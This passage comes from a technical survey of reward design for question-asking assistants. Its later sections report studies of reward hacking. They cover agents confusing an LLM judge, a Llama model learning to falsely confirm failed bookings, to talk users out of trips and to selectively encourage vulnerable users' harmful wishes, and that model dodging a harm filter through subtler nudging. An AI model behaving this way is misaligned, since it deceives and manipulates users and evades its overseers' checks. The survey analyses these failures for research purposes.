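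Clipping also makes burdensome questions more attractive on hard tasks. Suppose a high-effort question would raise the chance of success from 10% to 30%. Without clipping, and ignoring the bonuses, asking is worth 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, compared with 0.10 for staying silent. With clipping, the penalty reduces the agent's reward only when it succeeds, so asking is worth 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and becomes the better choice for the agent. If the 0.5 penalty accurately reflects the user's effort, the user would be better off without the question.

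The printed formula clips only the attempt's own reward and leaves the group's average unclipped. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, with four earning −0.05 and four earning −2.45. The average is −1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.20, so every attempt gets an advantage of (0 + 1.25)/1.20, or about +1.04. Training would reinforce all eight equally, including those with five exhausting questions. If the program clips the rewards before averaging them, all eight rewards become 0 and the agent learns nothing from this group. The code may well differ from the formula, so a designer who copies PPP should check which version the code uses.

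The problem is smaller when the task reward can fall between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues' main software task is to find the functions that need changing, and they measure success by F1, which gives partial credit. If the training reward does the same, an attempt scoring 0.6 keeps both bonuses and earns enough to offset the penalty for at least one high-effort question.

### Asking more without asking badly

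Sun and colleagues trained the open model Seed-OSS-36B and then removed parts of the reward. The proactivity score below is the percentage of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session counts as demanding if the agent asks a medium- or high-effort question, or if it gets a vague task wrong without asking anything. The preference score covers only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question.

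| Training, software task | Task score | Proactivity | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Full PPP reward | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| Without the effort term | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Without the preference term | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |

Without the effort term, proactivity ended up lower than before training. The agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, relying on the user for information it could have found itself, and its task score was about three points lower than with the full reward. With the effort term, the agent went from an average of 0.5 questions per session to 1.2, and nearly all the added questions were easy. Medium-effort questions increased at first and then declined, so the agent seems to have started asking more questions before it learned which ones to ask.

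The effort and preference terms also conflict. Removing the preference term raised proactivity from 75.55 to 87.15, and keeping it without the effort term gave a lower proactivity score than training on the task alone. A likely reason is that some simulated users want several questions, and an agent can satisfy that preference by asking bad questions.

In a preliminary test without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51% of them were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 90% were good, but the number of good questions also fell, from 2.39 to 0.72. Adding the bonuses raised the number of good questions to 1.02. As with household robots, penalties alone made the agent too reluctant to act, but it didn't become completely idle because a language model can already ask questions before training.

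The effort term mattered much less on the document-research tasks, where the proactivity score was 47.69 with it and 44.79 without it. The trained agent also learned to recognise vague requests. On vague software prompts, the share of sessions in which it asked anything rose from 50% to 100%, while it still seldom asked about precise prompts. However, if the 100% covers all 20 preferences, the agent also questioned the simulated users who wanted no questions.

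### How programmers rated the agent

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software problems with one of three anonymous agents. The study covered 100 tasks with each agent, 300 sessions in total.

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| Seed-OSS-36B with PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

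The higher rating came with almost no change in the number of problems resolved, which supports Sun and colleagues' view that people valued the better interaction. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of the PPP agent's sessions and often complained that the other two agents asked too few.

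However, the PPP agent asked more high-effort questions than either of the others, although its training had penalised such questions most heavily. Some participants found its questions excessive, generic or repetitive, and it sometimes kept asking for details that they could not provide. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra effort partly to a difference between simulated and real users. A simulated user can answer any low-effort question at once because the detailed prompt contains the answer, whereas a real person may not know it or have to look it up.

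The participants could also see the full problem description and a correct solution, so they were better prepared than someone reporting a fault they don't understand. Ordinary users would probably find more of the questions hard.

### Making suggestions without guessing repeatedly

An assistant also takes up the user's time when it proposes an answer for them to check. It can even guess repeatedly instead of thinking, because each rejection rules out one possibility and carries no penalty. Researchers can study this behaviour in *UserRL*, a set of training environments by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025). It has eight tasks, from travel planning to guessing games, in which the agent can talk to a simulated user, search for information, or submit an answer and learn whether it was right. Qian and colleagues set no penalty for extra turns.

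In one of the games, the agent must guess what the user is thinking of. Suppose it asks three good questions and then guesses correctly, earning rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If training scores each turn by its own reward, the questions score below average and the agent learns to stop asking, even though they led to the correct guess. Qian and colleagues found that this scheme quickly made training collapse.

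Their best scheme gives every turn in an attempt the same credit and scores the whole attempt by its discounted reward:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j.$$

The discount indirectly penalises questions. With $\gamma=0.8$, for example, a correct guess earns 0.64 on the third turn and 0.51 on the fourth, so an extra question is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least a quarter of its current value. Extra questions do not reduce the reward for a failed attempt, which is also true of PPP after clipping.

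With this scheme, an 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.565 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.508 when Qian and colleagues simply added up the rewards. But because every turn gets equal credit, an irrelevant question in a successful attempt earns as much as the one that revealed the answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that simple formulas for giving turns different amounts of credit did not consistently help.

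In two of the games, Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with real people, and the models did better. The 4-billion-parameter model's success at guessing what the user had in mind rose from 61% to 78%. The people treated the game as a joint effort and volunteered hints, whereas the simulated user mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Busy people who did not ask for help may volunteer fewer hints.

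Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, used three of the UserRL games to look for a better trade-off between success and demands on the user. The obvious reward subtracts a fixed penalty $w$ for each of the $U$ actions that involve the user:

$$R-w\,U.$$

Yao and colleagues tried three increasing values of the weight $w$. The penalty reduced the user's effort, but it also made the agent explore less, so performance fell. The Smart Help robot similarly explored less when it was penalised from the start. Yao and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight isn't enough, because the agent still has no effective way to gather and use information.

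Their own method, BAO, first trains the model on examples from GPT-4o that demonstrate two habits. The agent reviews its earlier assumptions when new evidence contradicts them, and it plans its remaining turns so that it gathers information before answering. Reinforcement learning then sets $w=0$ and penalises a request to the user only if the previous action was also one:

$$r_t\leftarrow r_t-\lambda\quad\text{if actions }t-1\text{ and }t\text{ both involve the user}.$$

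The first suggestion therefore carries no penalty, and neither does another made after the agent has gone to find more information. The rule treats two requests in a row as a sign that the agent learned nothing in between, rather than measuring how much it learned. This overlooks the fact that a rejected suggestion does rule something out.

A second penalty applies to failed attempts that end early, often because the agent has used up its text allowance by thinking too long. An attempt that fails after $T'$ of $T$ turns loses $0.01\,(T-T')$, so failing after three of 15 turns loses 0.12. The penalty also keeps the agent from avoiding the first penalty by doing very little.

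The penalty for consecutive requests is tiny. With $\lambda=0.002$, ten suggestions in a row lose 0.018, while a correct answer in two of the three games earns 1. The penalty can still affect training because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. When attempts differ only in their penalties, that spread is very small, and dividing by it turns differences of a few thousandths into a strong training signal. When some attempts succeed, the penalty has little effect. This may be why changing $\lambda$ tenfold made little difference in the game where Yao and colleagues tested it. The share of actions that involved the user stayed between 21% and 24%.

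The next table gives their results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent has to infer a mathematical rule in Function, what the user is thinking of in Telepathy, and a story's hidden twist in Turtle. "Submissions" is the share of the agent's actions that asked the user to check an answer.

| Training | Function: score | Submissions | Telepathy: score | Submissions | Turtle: score | Submissions |
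|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.53 | 38% | 0.66 | 43% | 0.06 | 76% |
| BAO | 0.69 | 21% | 0.66 | 19% | 0.11 | 29% |
| BAO without the penalties | 0.72 | 38% | 0.56 | 53% | 0.08 | 87% |
| BAO without the demonstrated habits | 0.47 | 25% | 0.56 | 15% | 0.11 | 34% |

BAO asked the user to check answers much less often than UserRL and scored at least as well in every game. The clearest gain was in Function, where it solved 54 of 78 problems and UserRL solved 41. Both scored low in Turtle, where Yao and colleagues found that agents, especially those trained with UserRL, exploited the model that judged their answers. The penalties account for most of the drop in requests to check answers. Most of the gain in Function comes from the demonstrated habits, and removing the penalties raised the score there slightly.

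These results are about suggestions, because Yao and colleagues count only submitted answers as involving the user and treat clarifying questions as actions on the environment. That makes sense in Function, where a program answers the questions, but in the other two games they stand for questions to a person. The measure divides submissions by a total that includes the questions, so an agent that asked ten clarifying questions before each suggestion would appear to make few demands on the user. A designer of a real assistant would need to penalise both suggestions and questions, as PPP does for questions.

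### Crediting the question that helped

If the reward arrives only at the end, useful questions, mistakes and later corrections in the same attempt all receive the same credit (*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, 2026). A more precise reward has to estimate what each question contributed. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking how much the user's answer changes what the agent does next.

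After an attempt, the training program takes the agent's next action, made up of $L$ *tokens* (words or parts of words) $y_1,\dots,y_L$. It computes how probable the model finds each token with the user's answer in the conversation, and again after replacing the answer with "No information found." The reward for the question is the average difference:

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[\log P(y_k\mid\text{with answer})-\log P(y_k\mid\text{without answer})\big].$$

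Suppose the coffee helper asks which drink the user wants, hears "tea", and switches on the kettle. If the probability of that action is 95% with the answer and 50% without it, and the action is treated as a single token, the reward for the question is log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. If the probability without the answer were 90%, the reward would be only 0.05. The helper would earn no reward for asking whether the user likes the kitchen, because the answer doesn't affect the next action.

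The full training signal combines this with success at the task:

$$A=A_{\text{task}}+\beta\,g\,A_{\text{info}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{s/T}}.$$

Here, $s$ is the spread of task rewards in the group, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. When all attempts earn the same task reward, $g$ is 0.5 and the agent can still learn which questions were informative. As the spread grows, $g$ falls towards zero and the task reward dominates. Groups with identical results are common early in training. In one customer-service benchmark they made up 76% to 81% of all groups, and an agent trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them.

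Kong and colleagues compared InfoPO with UserRL's best scheme on 13 measures covering conversation, programming and customer service. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.455 with InfoPO and 0.395 with UserRL, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.481 and 0.416. When they trained the smaller model on the information reward without the task reward, it averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training. The information reward is therefore a useful addition to the task reward but can't replace it.

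A reward like this might encourage vague, open questions that draw long answers. Kong and colleagues found that, of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% asked about a specific detail relevant to the task and 12% were generic. Without the factor $g$, generic questions became much more common and conversations grew longer.

InfoPO still has two problems. It measures whether the user's reply changed the agent's next action, so a question can earn as much reward for a misleading reply as for a helpful one. It also gives almost no reward for confirming a choice the agent was about to make, although a user would want the agent to check before an irreversible payment. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) avoids the first problem by rewarding a question for the information it provides about the correct answer, but the designer then has to know that answer during training.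 Neither reward, as defined, includes the user's effort.

Another way to measure a question's value is to try alternatives. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) stop an attempt at one point, sample eight different questions, and continue the attempt from each. They then train the model to prefer the question whose continuation collects the necessary evidence sooner. On one set of questions that require several searches, this training raised the share of required evidence their 8-billion-parameter model found from 78.3% to 89.5%, after asking an equal number of questions. In a simulated shop's customer service, the trained model completed more than twice as many tasks and asked fewer questions. However, two human raters agreed with the training rule about which question was better in only 65% and 68% of cases, where chance would give 50%. They agreed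 with each other in only 68%, so a question's usefulness may be hard to judge before seeing where it leads.

Designers who know which details are missing can list them and reward questions about them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives 0.8 for a question about at least one missing detail and 1 for a question that covers them all. It deducts 0.8 for a question that targets none, and 2 for answering too early. The last penalty discourages false passivity, which PPP penalises only through task failure. But if training adds up the rewards from each turn, the agent would gain by spreading its questions out, much as the household helper gained by lifting the same cup repeatedly. Asking about three missing details one at a time would earn 2.4, while asking about them together would earn 1.

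*Asking What Matters* (2026) reduces this incentive by scoring proportions. For software requests, it measures the share of questions that are not already answered in the request, the share that do not duplicate each other, and the share that a typical user could answer. Ten good questions therefore score no higher on these three proportions than two. It also measures the questions' relevance to the task.

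Researchers disagree about whether a good question should earn a reward if the task fails. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards helpful and efficient questioning only if the final answer is correct, to avoid rewarding misleading reasoning. Kong and colleagues want to reward "honorable failures", where the agent asks the right question but can't carry out the task. Requiring a correct answer suits tasks that the model already solves fairly often. On harder tasks, most attempts would earn no reward for asking well, so the model would get little training signal about which questions to ask.

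Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to teach an agent when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied a game in which the agent must work out which object a user means. Before training, the model chose its questions so badly that it earned less than it would have by never asking. Training it to imitate an ideal questioner worked better than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, when the game required several questions. The paper's own reinforcement-learning method, which trains only the choice between asking and answering, matched imitation. Imitation requires knowing the right object and the remaining candidates at every step, which is easy in a game but rarely possible with real requests.

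### Questions that pay off later

All of these rewards score a question on the current task alone, but some questions help only with later tasks. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but has never mentioned it. An assistant that asks about this while arranging something else can later decline an invitation to a crowded event that it would otherwise accept on the user's behalf.

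PPP would probably penalise this question. The detailed prompt for the current task doesn't contain the answer, so the question would count as medium-effort at best and lose 0.1, with no later task to repay it. Wu and colleagues instead define the value of a way of asking, $\pi$, as its expected benefit over the user's future tasks minus the cost of the questions:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\text{future tasks}}[U]-C(\pi).$$

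In one test, eight leading models assisted 20 simulated users who had 284 hidden preferences between them. Giving a model the relevant preference raised its success on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Instructing models to ask about lasting preferences achieved at most 15.5% of that gain. To train models to ask, a designer would have to let each episode run over several tasks with the same user, so that the benefit of asking arrives before the episode ends.

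## How the reward is gamed or misses what users want

A helper *games* its reward when it increases the proxy reward without improving the true objective, as when it repeatedly lifts the same cup and puts it down. It can also follow the reward as intended and still fail the user, because the reward omits something the user values. Theory gives reasons to expect both problems with almost any proxy reward, and experiments with simulated users have produced several examples.

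### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give "safe" an exact meaning. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, so a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, though it may leave the true reward unchanged.

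Skalse and colleagues proved that hardly any proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy must rank the policies in a set exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards values them all equally. This holds for any set that contains an open set, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every slight change to the probabilities with which the helper chooses its actions. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

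The set of all policies meets the condition. So does the set of policies whose reward is within a fixed margin of the best, and so does the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by assuming that training will discard bad or very random policies.

The coffee example shows why probabilities matter. The proxy ranks the helpful, idle and meddling helpers correctly. Suppose a mixed helper chooses at random each morning, behaving like the helpful one with probability 0.1 and like the meddling one with probability 0.9.

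| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average $\Delta V-\Delta C$, in user steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.90 | +10 |
| Mixed | 0.20 | −0.8 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the mixed helper above the idle one, even though the mixed helper leaves the user worse off. Real helpers don't usually choose at random between good and bad behaviour, but a helper that acts on uncertain guesses is right on some mornings and wrong on others, which has the same effect on its averages.

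Skalse and colleagues use this kind of mixing to prove the simplest case, in which the helper may choose a whole policy at random. Idling is worth the same as a mixture with 3.3% helpful mornings under the proxy, and one with 16.7% under the true objective. Any mixture between those percentages scores higher than idling under the proxy but lower under the true objective. The 10% in the table is the midpoint. A proxy avoids this disagreement only if the two percentages are equal for every policy.

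The impossibility result doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where every true reward has at least one useful unhackable proxy that differs from it. In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that credits only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that credits only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. However, most reinforcement learning adjusts action probabilities, so it searches the larger set of policies where the impossibility result applies.

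### What happens to things the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models which way training will push when a reward omits something valuable, which the unhackability result doesn't predict. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The proxy reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and a robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

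If this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something the proxy includes.

In the coffee example, suppose that the omitted attribute is the user's wish to make the coffee alone. The task takes ten steps, of which the helper takes over $x$. This user likes being spared some of the work but also enjoys doing it, and each pleasure has diminishing returns:

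$$U=4\sqrt{x}+6\sqrt{10-x}.$$

| Steps the helper takes over | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the user, $U$ | 19.0 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 18.0 | 12.6 |

The user is happiest when the helper does about three steps. A proxy reward that only counts how many steps the helper does keeps rising past that point, so training pushes the helper to do ten, which leaves the user much worse off than with no helper.

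Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push a person's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, so that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

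Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. It holds if the value added by each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources that unit uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that values and resource use add up across attributes and that the resources needed for a further unit never approach zero. In a model of a content feed with four equally valued attributes, rewarding only two of them eventually left overall utility below its starting level for all six possible pairs.

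The second condition doesn't hold in the kitchen. At worst, the user completes none of the steps, so the loss can't exceed 12.6. A software assistant that manages someone's money or writes to their friends could do much more damage.

### Collecting credit without helping

A helper can game each part of the reward in a different way. Some of these exploits are predictions from the formulas, and others have appeared in experiments.

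| Exploit | Sign that it may be happening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy sub-goals over important ones | The helper completes more sub-goals, but the user spends as long on the task | Predicted |
| Splitting work to collect more credit | Credit per task rises, but the number of finished tasks doesn't | Predicted, with a related case in a racing game |
| Creating the need for help | Users get stuck more often with the helper than without it | Predicted |
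| Pleasing the judge | Scores fall sharply when a different judge marks the work | Observed in a language-model game |
| Steering the user | Users' goals drift towards those the helper can meet | Observed with simulated users |
| Avoiding the penalty detector | Recorded errors fall, but the user's extra work doesn't | Observed with simulated users |

Flat credit makes quick sub-goals more attractive than valuable ones. Suppose the milk is in the garage, eight steps away, and the helper has time either to fetch it or to deal with both the cup and the machine. Dealing with the cup and the machine earns 1.94 and saves the user six steps, while fetching the milk earns only 0.92 but saves eight. With the milk in the kitchen fridge, flat credit couldn't cause this mistake, because any two sub-goals save the user at least six steps and any one saves at most four.

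Crediting the assistant for the steps it saves the user would fix the example, but steps are an imperfect measure of importance. Fetching someone's heart pills might save them only four steps. The designer could ask users which sub-goals matter most, although their answers may change with the situation.

An assistant that influences what counts as a unit of work could split a task into more units for credit. If it writes its own plan, for example, it could divide "make coffee" into twenty items and tick them off. Skalse and colleagues mention the closest demonstrated case, a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

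Crediting each sub-goal only once partly protects the reward from gaming. The hidden-twist game that Yao and colleagues used to test BAO rewards each component of the explanation only the first time the agent covers it, but this relies on a list of components that the agent can't edit. If the assistant writes the list, the designer also has to cap the total credit for each task, which requires knowing what the task is worth.

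A helper can also earn reward by creating a need and then meeting it. Suppose training uses Smart Help's weights, with +20 for needed help and a net −10 for unneeded help, and counts help as needed if the user can't do the task at that moment. The helper could move a mug from within the user's reach to a shelf above it, then fetch the mug back down. With four steps each way and a penalty of 0.12 per step, this earns 20 − 8 × 0.12 = 19.04, whereas bringing the mug directly loses about 10.

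To prevent this, the program should check whether the user could have completed the sub-goal in a home the helper had never touched, which again requires a simulated run without the helper. This check would not catch neglect. A helper could notice the milk running out, stay silent, and earn credit for solving the problem the next morning. It would pass the check because it moved nothing. The user would be no worse off than without a helper, but would get less help than they could have had. Only a penalty for missed needs would discourage this.

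### Pleasing the judge

Many rewards for language-model assistants depend on another language model's judgement, so an agent can earn more by persuading that model than by doing the task. Yao and colleagues observed this in the hidden-twist game, where the small model Qwen3-8B played the user and scored the explanations during training. Agents learned to submit long answers that confused it into revealing hidden information or awarding points for explanations that didn't meet its own criteria.

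For testing, Yao and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o in both roles and compared test scores with training scores. Both agents in the table have 4 billion parameters. The training scores are approximate and were calculated from the reported ratios and test scores.

| Training method | Training score | Test score | Test score ÷ training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.154 |
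| BAO | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.575 |

The UserRL agent scored about twice as high as BAO's agent in training but about half as high in the test, so a designer who saw only the training scores would choose UserRL's. BAO's agent kept 57.5% of its training score in the test, compared with 15.4% for UserRL's. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller agents with 1.7 billion parameters.

These ratios can reflect differences between the judges as well as gaming. GPT-4o may mark more strictly than Qwen3-8B or answer the agent's questions differently, and either would lower the scores even of an agent that wasn't gaming the reward. Having both models mark the same transcripts would separate the effects. Comparing the two agents is more informative because the judge changed in the same way for both.

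Longer answers alone don't show that an agent is gaming the judge. UserRL's responses also grew much longer in the game about mathematical rules, where a program checks the answers instead of a language model. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agent was overthinking. Longer answers are most concerning when the judge's score rises with them but a second judge doesn't confirm the improvement.

BAO reduces exploitation of the judge because its agent submits answers less often, but the judge is still as easy to confuse as before. A designer can also change judges during training or have a program check whatever can be checked automatically. However, a second language model may share some of the first one's weaknesses, and few of the things people want from an assistant are as easy to check as a number.

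### Steering the user

All the rewards in the coffee example treat the user's goal as fixed. If the helper can influence the goal, it can earn more by making the user want something that is easier to provide. A helper that is better at making tea than coffee could set out the tea before the user has decided what to drink, to nudge the user towards it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this incentive with a simulated recommender. The simulated users chose items they liked, and their tastes gradually moved towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users whose tastes fell in two particular regions chose more predictably, which let a recommender achieve higher engagement, defined as how well the chosen items match the user's tastes at the time.

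Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that looked only at the next choice with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. They then valued the same chosen items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, as a proxy for how they would have changed with no recommender.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
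|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% but led users to items that would have been worthless to them at the start. Looking only one choice ahead reduced this shift in tastes but did not prevent it. The penalised recommender, whose reward weighted all three measures equally, kept users close to their original tastes but got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version.

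A designer can't directly observe real users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. Its estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but overstated how well the unpenalised one served users' initial tastes, giving it a score of 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

The experiment shows that the incentive exists but gives little evidence of how common or strong it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which changing users' tastes would increase the reward. The penalty also can't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary change of mind. If a user tries tea because the helper offered it and is glad to have discovered it, the helper still loses reward.

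Language models can steer people by talking to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating when the model mentioned the error.

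The model learned to falsely tell users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user should make the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Talking the user out of a trip is a clear case of steering towards a goal the model can meet, because a user who no longer wants a ticket won't object when the model fails to book one.

A model may steer only a few of its users. Williams and colleagues trained one on simulated conversations about personal problems, in which 2% of the users were easy to influence and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. The model learned to recognise these users from the background it had about them, and encouraged them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't differ from its scores before training. A designer would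 be more likely to notice the problem by comparing outcomes for different kinds of user and reading conversations like those used in training.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the user feedback, and they acknowledge that some of it is unrealistic. They argue that a minority of real people might plausibly give such feedback, and that a minority is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training. All the models tested are now old, so the experiment is better evidence of what such feedback rewards than of how current assistants behave.

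### Avoiding the penalty detector

A penalty discourages only the behaviour that the training program can detect. If the program checks only the table for unwanted objects, the helper can leave an unwanted teapot on the floor. If it counts messages, the helper can replace five short interruptions with one long one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares this to a problem in economics, where an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions they can only partly observe.

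Williams and colleagues saw this happen when they tried to stop the booking assistant from lying. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The assistant stopped lying but instead learned to nudge users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Users ended up without a ticket either way, and the nudging was harder to detect than a false confirmation, which a traveller would eventually discover.

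They tried four versions of the filter, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and one that used the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do, but none was consistently the best. Adding general safety examples also did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the flattery and toxicity tests, so a designer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

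BAO penalises consecutive submissions, but an agent could avoid the penalty by making a pointless query between every two submissions. About half of its actions would then be submissions. In every game, submissions made up less than a third of the BAO agents' actions, so the agents evidently didn't settle on strict alternation, although these averages don't measure how useful their queries were.

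A penalty on results is harder to evade than a penalty on particular acts. If the program counts the extra steps the user has to take, the penalty applies wherever the helper leaves the teapot in the user's way. But counting extra steps requires a comparison with a morning without the helper, which the designer adopted the proxy to avoid. When a harm appears late, such as a missed flight, the episode may also end before the program can count it.

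### How much loss to expect

An imperfect proxy need not do more harm than good. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and describe their own definition as arguably too strict. It treats policies that the proxy undervalues the same as those it overvalues. For example, bringing the unlisted sugar helps the user but scores below idling, so training will avoid it and the user only misses some help. Policies with a high proxy reward and a low true reward are the dangerous ones.

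The theorem also doesn't account for the size of the loss. In the coffee example, a mixture of helpful and meddling mornings can score above idling while leaving the user worse off, but by at most 1.6 steps a morning on average. Many users would accept that risk. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a disagreement only when the true rewards differ by more than a chosen margin, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

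*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability too restrictive and proposes a more practical standard. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a *reference policy*, such as the helper's behaviour before training. This excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking then means that the policy that is best by the proxy does worse than the reference:

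$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the proxies it corrects are not hackable in this sense.

Leaving the correlation requirement aside, whether the proxy passes the inequality test depends on the user. The reference here is a helper that does nothing. If a user only wants to save effort when making coffee, the helper with the highest proxy reward saves nearly all ten steps, so the proxy passes. The same proxy fails for a user who enjoys making coffee, because complete help lowers the value of the morning from 19.0 to 12.6.

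That user would still have gained if training had stopped in time, because the first three steps of help raised the value to 22.8. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same pattern, in which the true reward rose alongside the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. In one set of nine tests with deliberately flawed rewards, optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that limited optimisation can be safe under certain conditions. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain for the person. Otherwise, the person can reward the attributes that matter most now, let the robot make a small change, and then revise the reward. This works as long as the robot sacrifices an omitted attribute only when this improves a rewarded one. If the robot might destroy things for almost no benefit,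 the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

For the coffee drinker, revising the reward would mean checking after every step or two whether they want more help. The checks have to be frequent because harmful behaviour can appear quickly. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely acceptably, and it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. Users' ratings, the proxy for what users wanted, were still rising at that point, so a designer who waited for them to level off would have stopped training too late.

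## Testing the reward against users

The reward can keep rising while the user's situation gets worse, so a designer needs another measure to judge the trained helper. The table lists four tests, from cheapest to most expensive. None of the studies described below ran all four, and the stopping rules are proposals based on their results, not established standards.

| Test | What the designer does | Result that should stop deployment |
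|---|---|---|
| Held-out measures | Tracks quantities that the reward leaves out | The reward rises while the user's own work increases |
| Closed-loop test | Runs the same simulated days with and without the helper, using several kinds of reacting user | The helper adds work for any plausible user, or the verdict depends on which program plays the user |
| Study with people | Gives people their own tasks, with and without the helper | People are no better off, one group is clearly worse off, or the helper does something unauthorised |
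| Reward–satisfaction check | Has people rate several versions of the helper that earn different rewards | People clearly prefer a version with a lower reward |

### Measures kept out of the reward

The designer should choose the held-out measures before training starts. For the coffee helper, they could be the number of steps the user takes, the number of objects the user puts back, and the time until the coffee is ready. If the irrelevance penalty is too low, the reward can rank the meddling helper above the idle one. Counting the user's steps reveals this mistake, because the user takes 12 steps with the meddling helper and 10 with the idle one.

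The measures used to test the reward against users also have to stay out of every other design decision. If a designer trains 20 helpers and keeps the one whose users took the fewest steps, the step count acts as a second reward, and the chosen helper's score is partly luck. If a language model scores the helper during training, a different model should score it in the test.

### A simulated user who reacts

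Researchers have often tested household helpers by replaying a recording of someone's day and checking whether the helper's moves match what the person did next. The recorded person can't respond, so a misplaced plate counts as one wrong prediction and has no further consequences. Patel and Chernova measured how much this matters by running the same helpers with a user who does respond.

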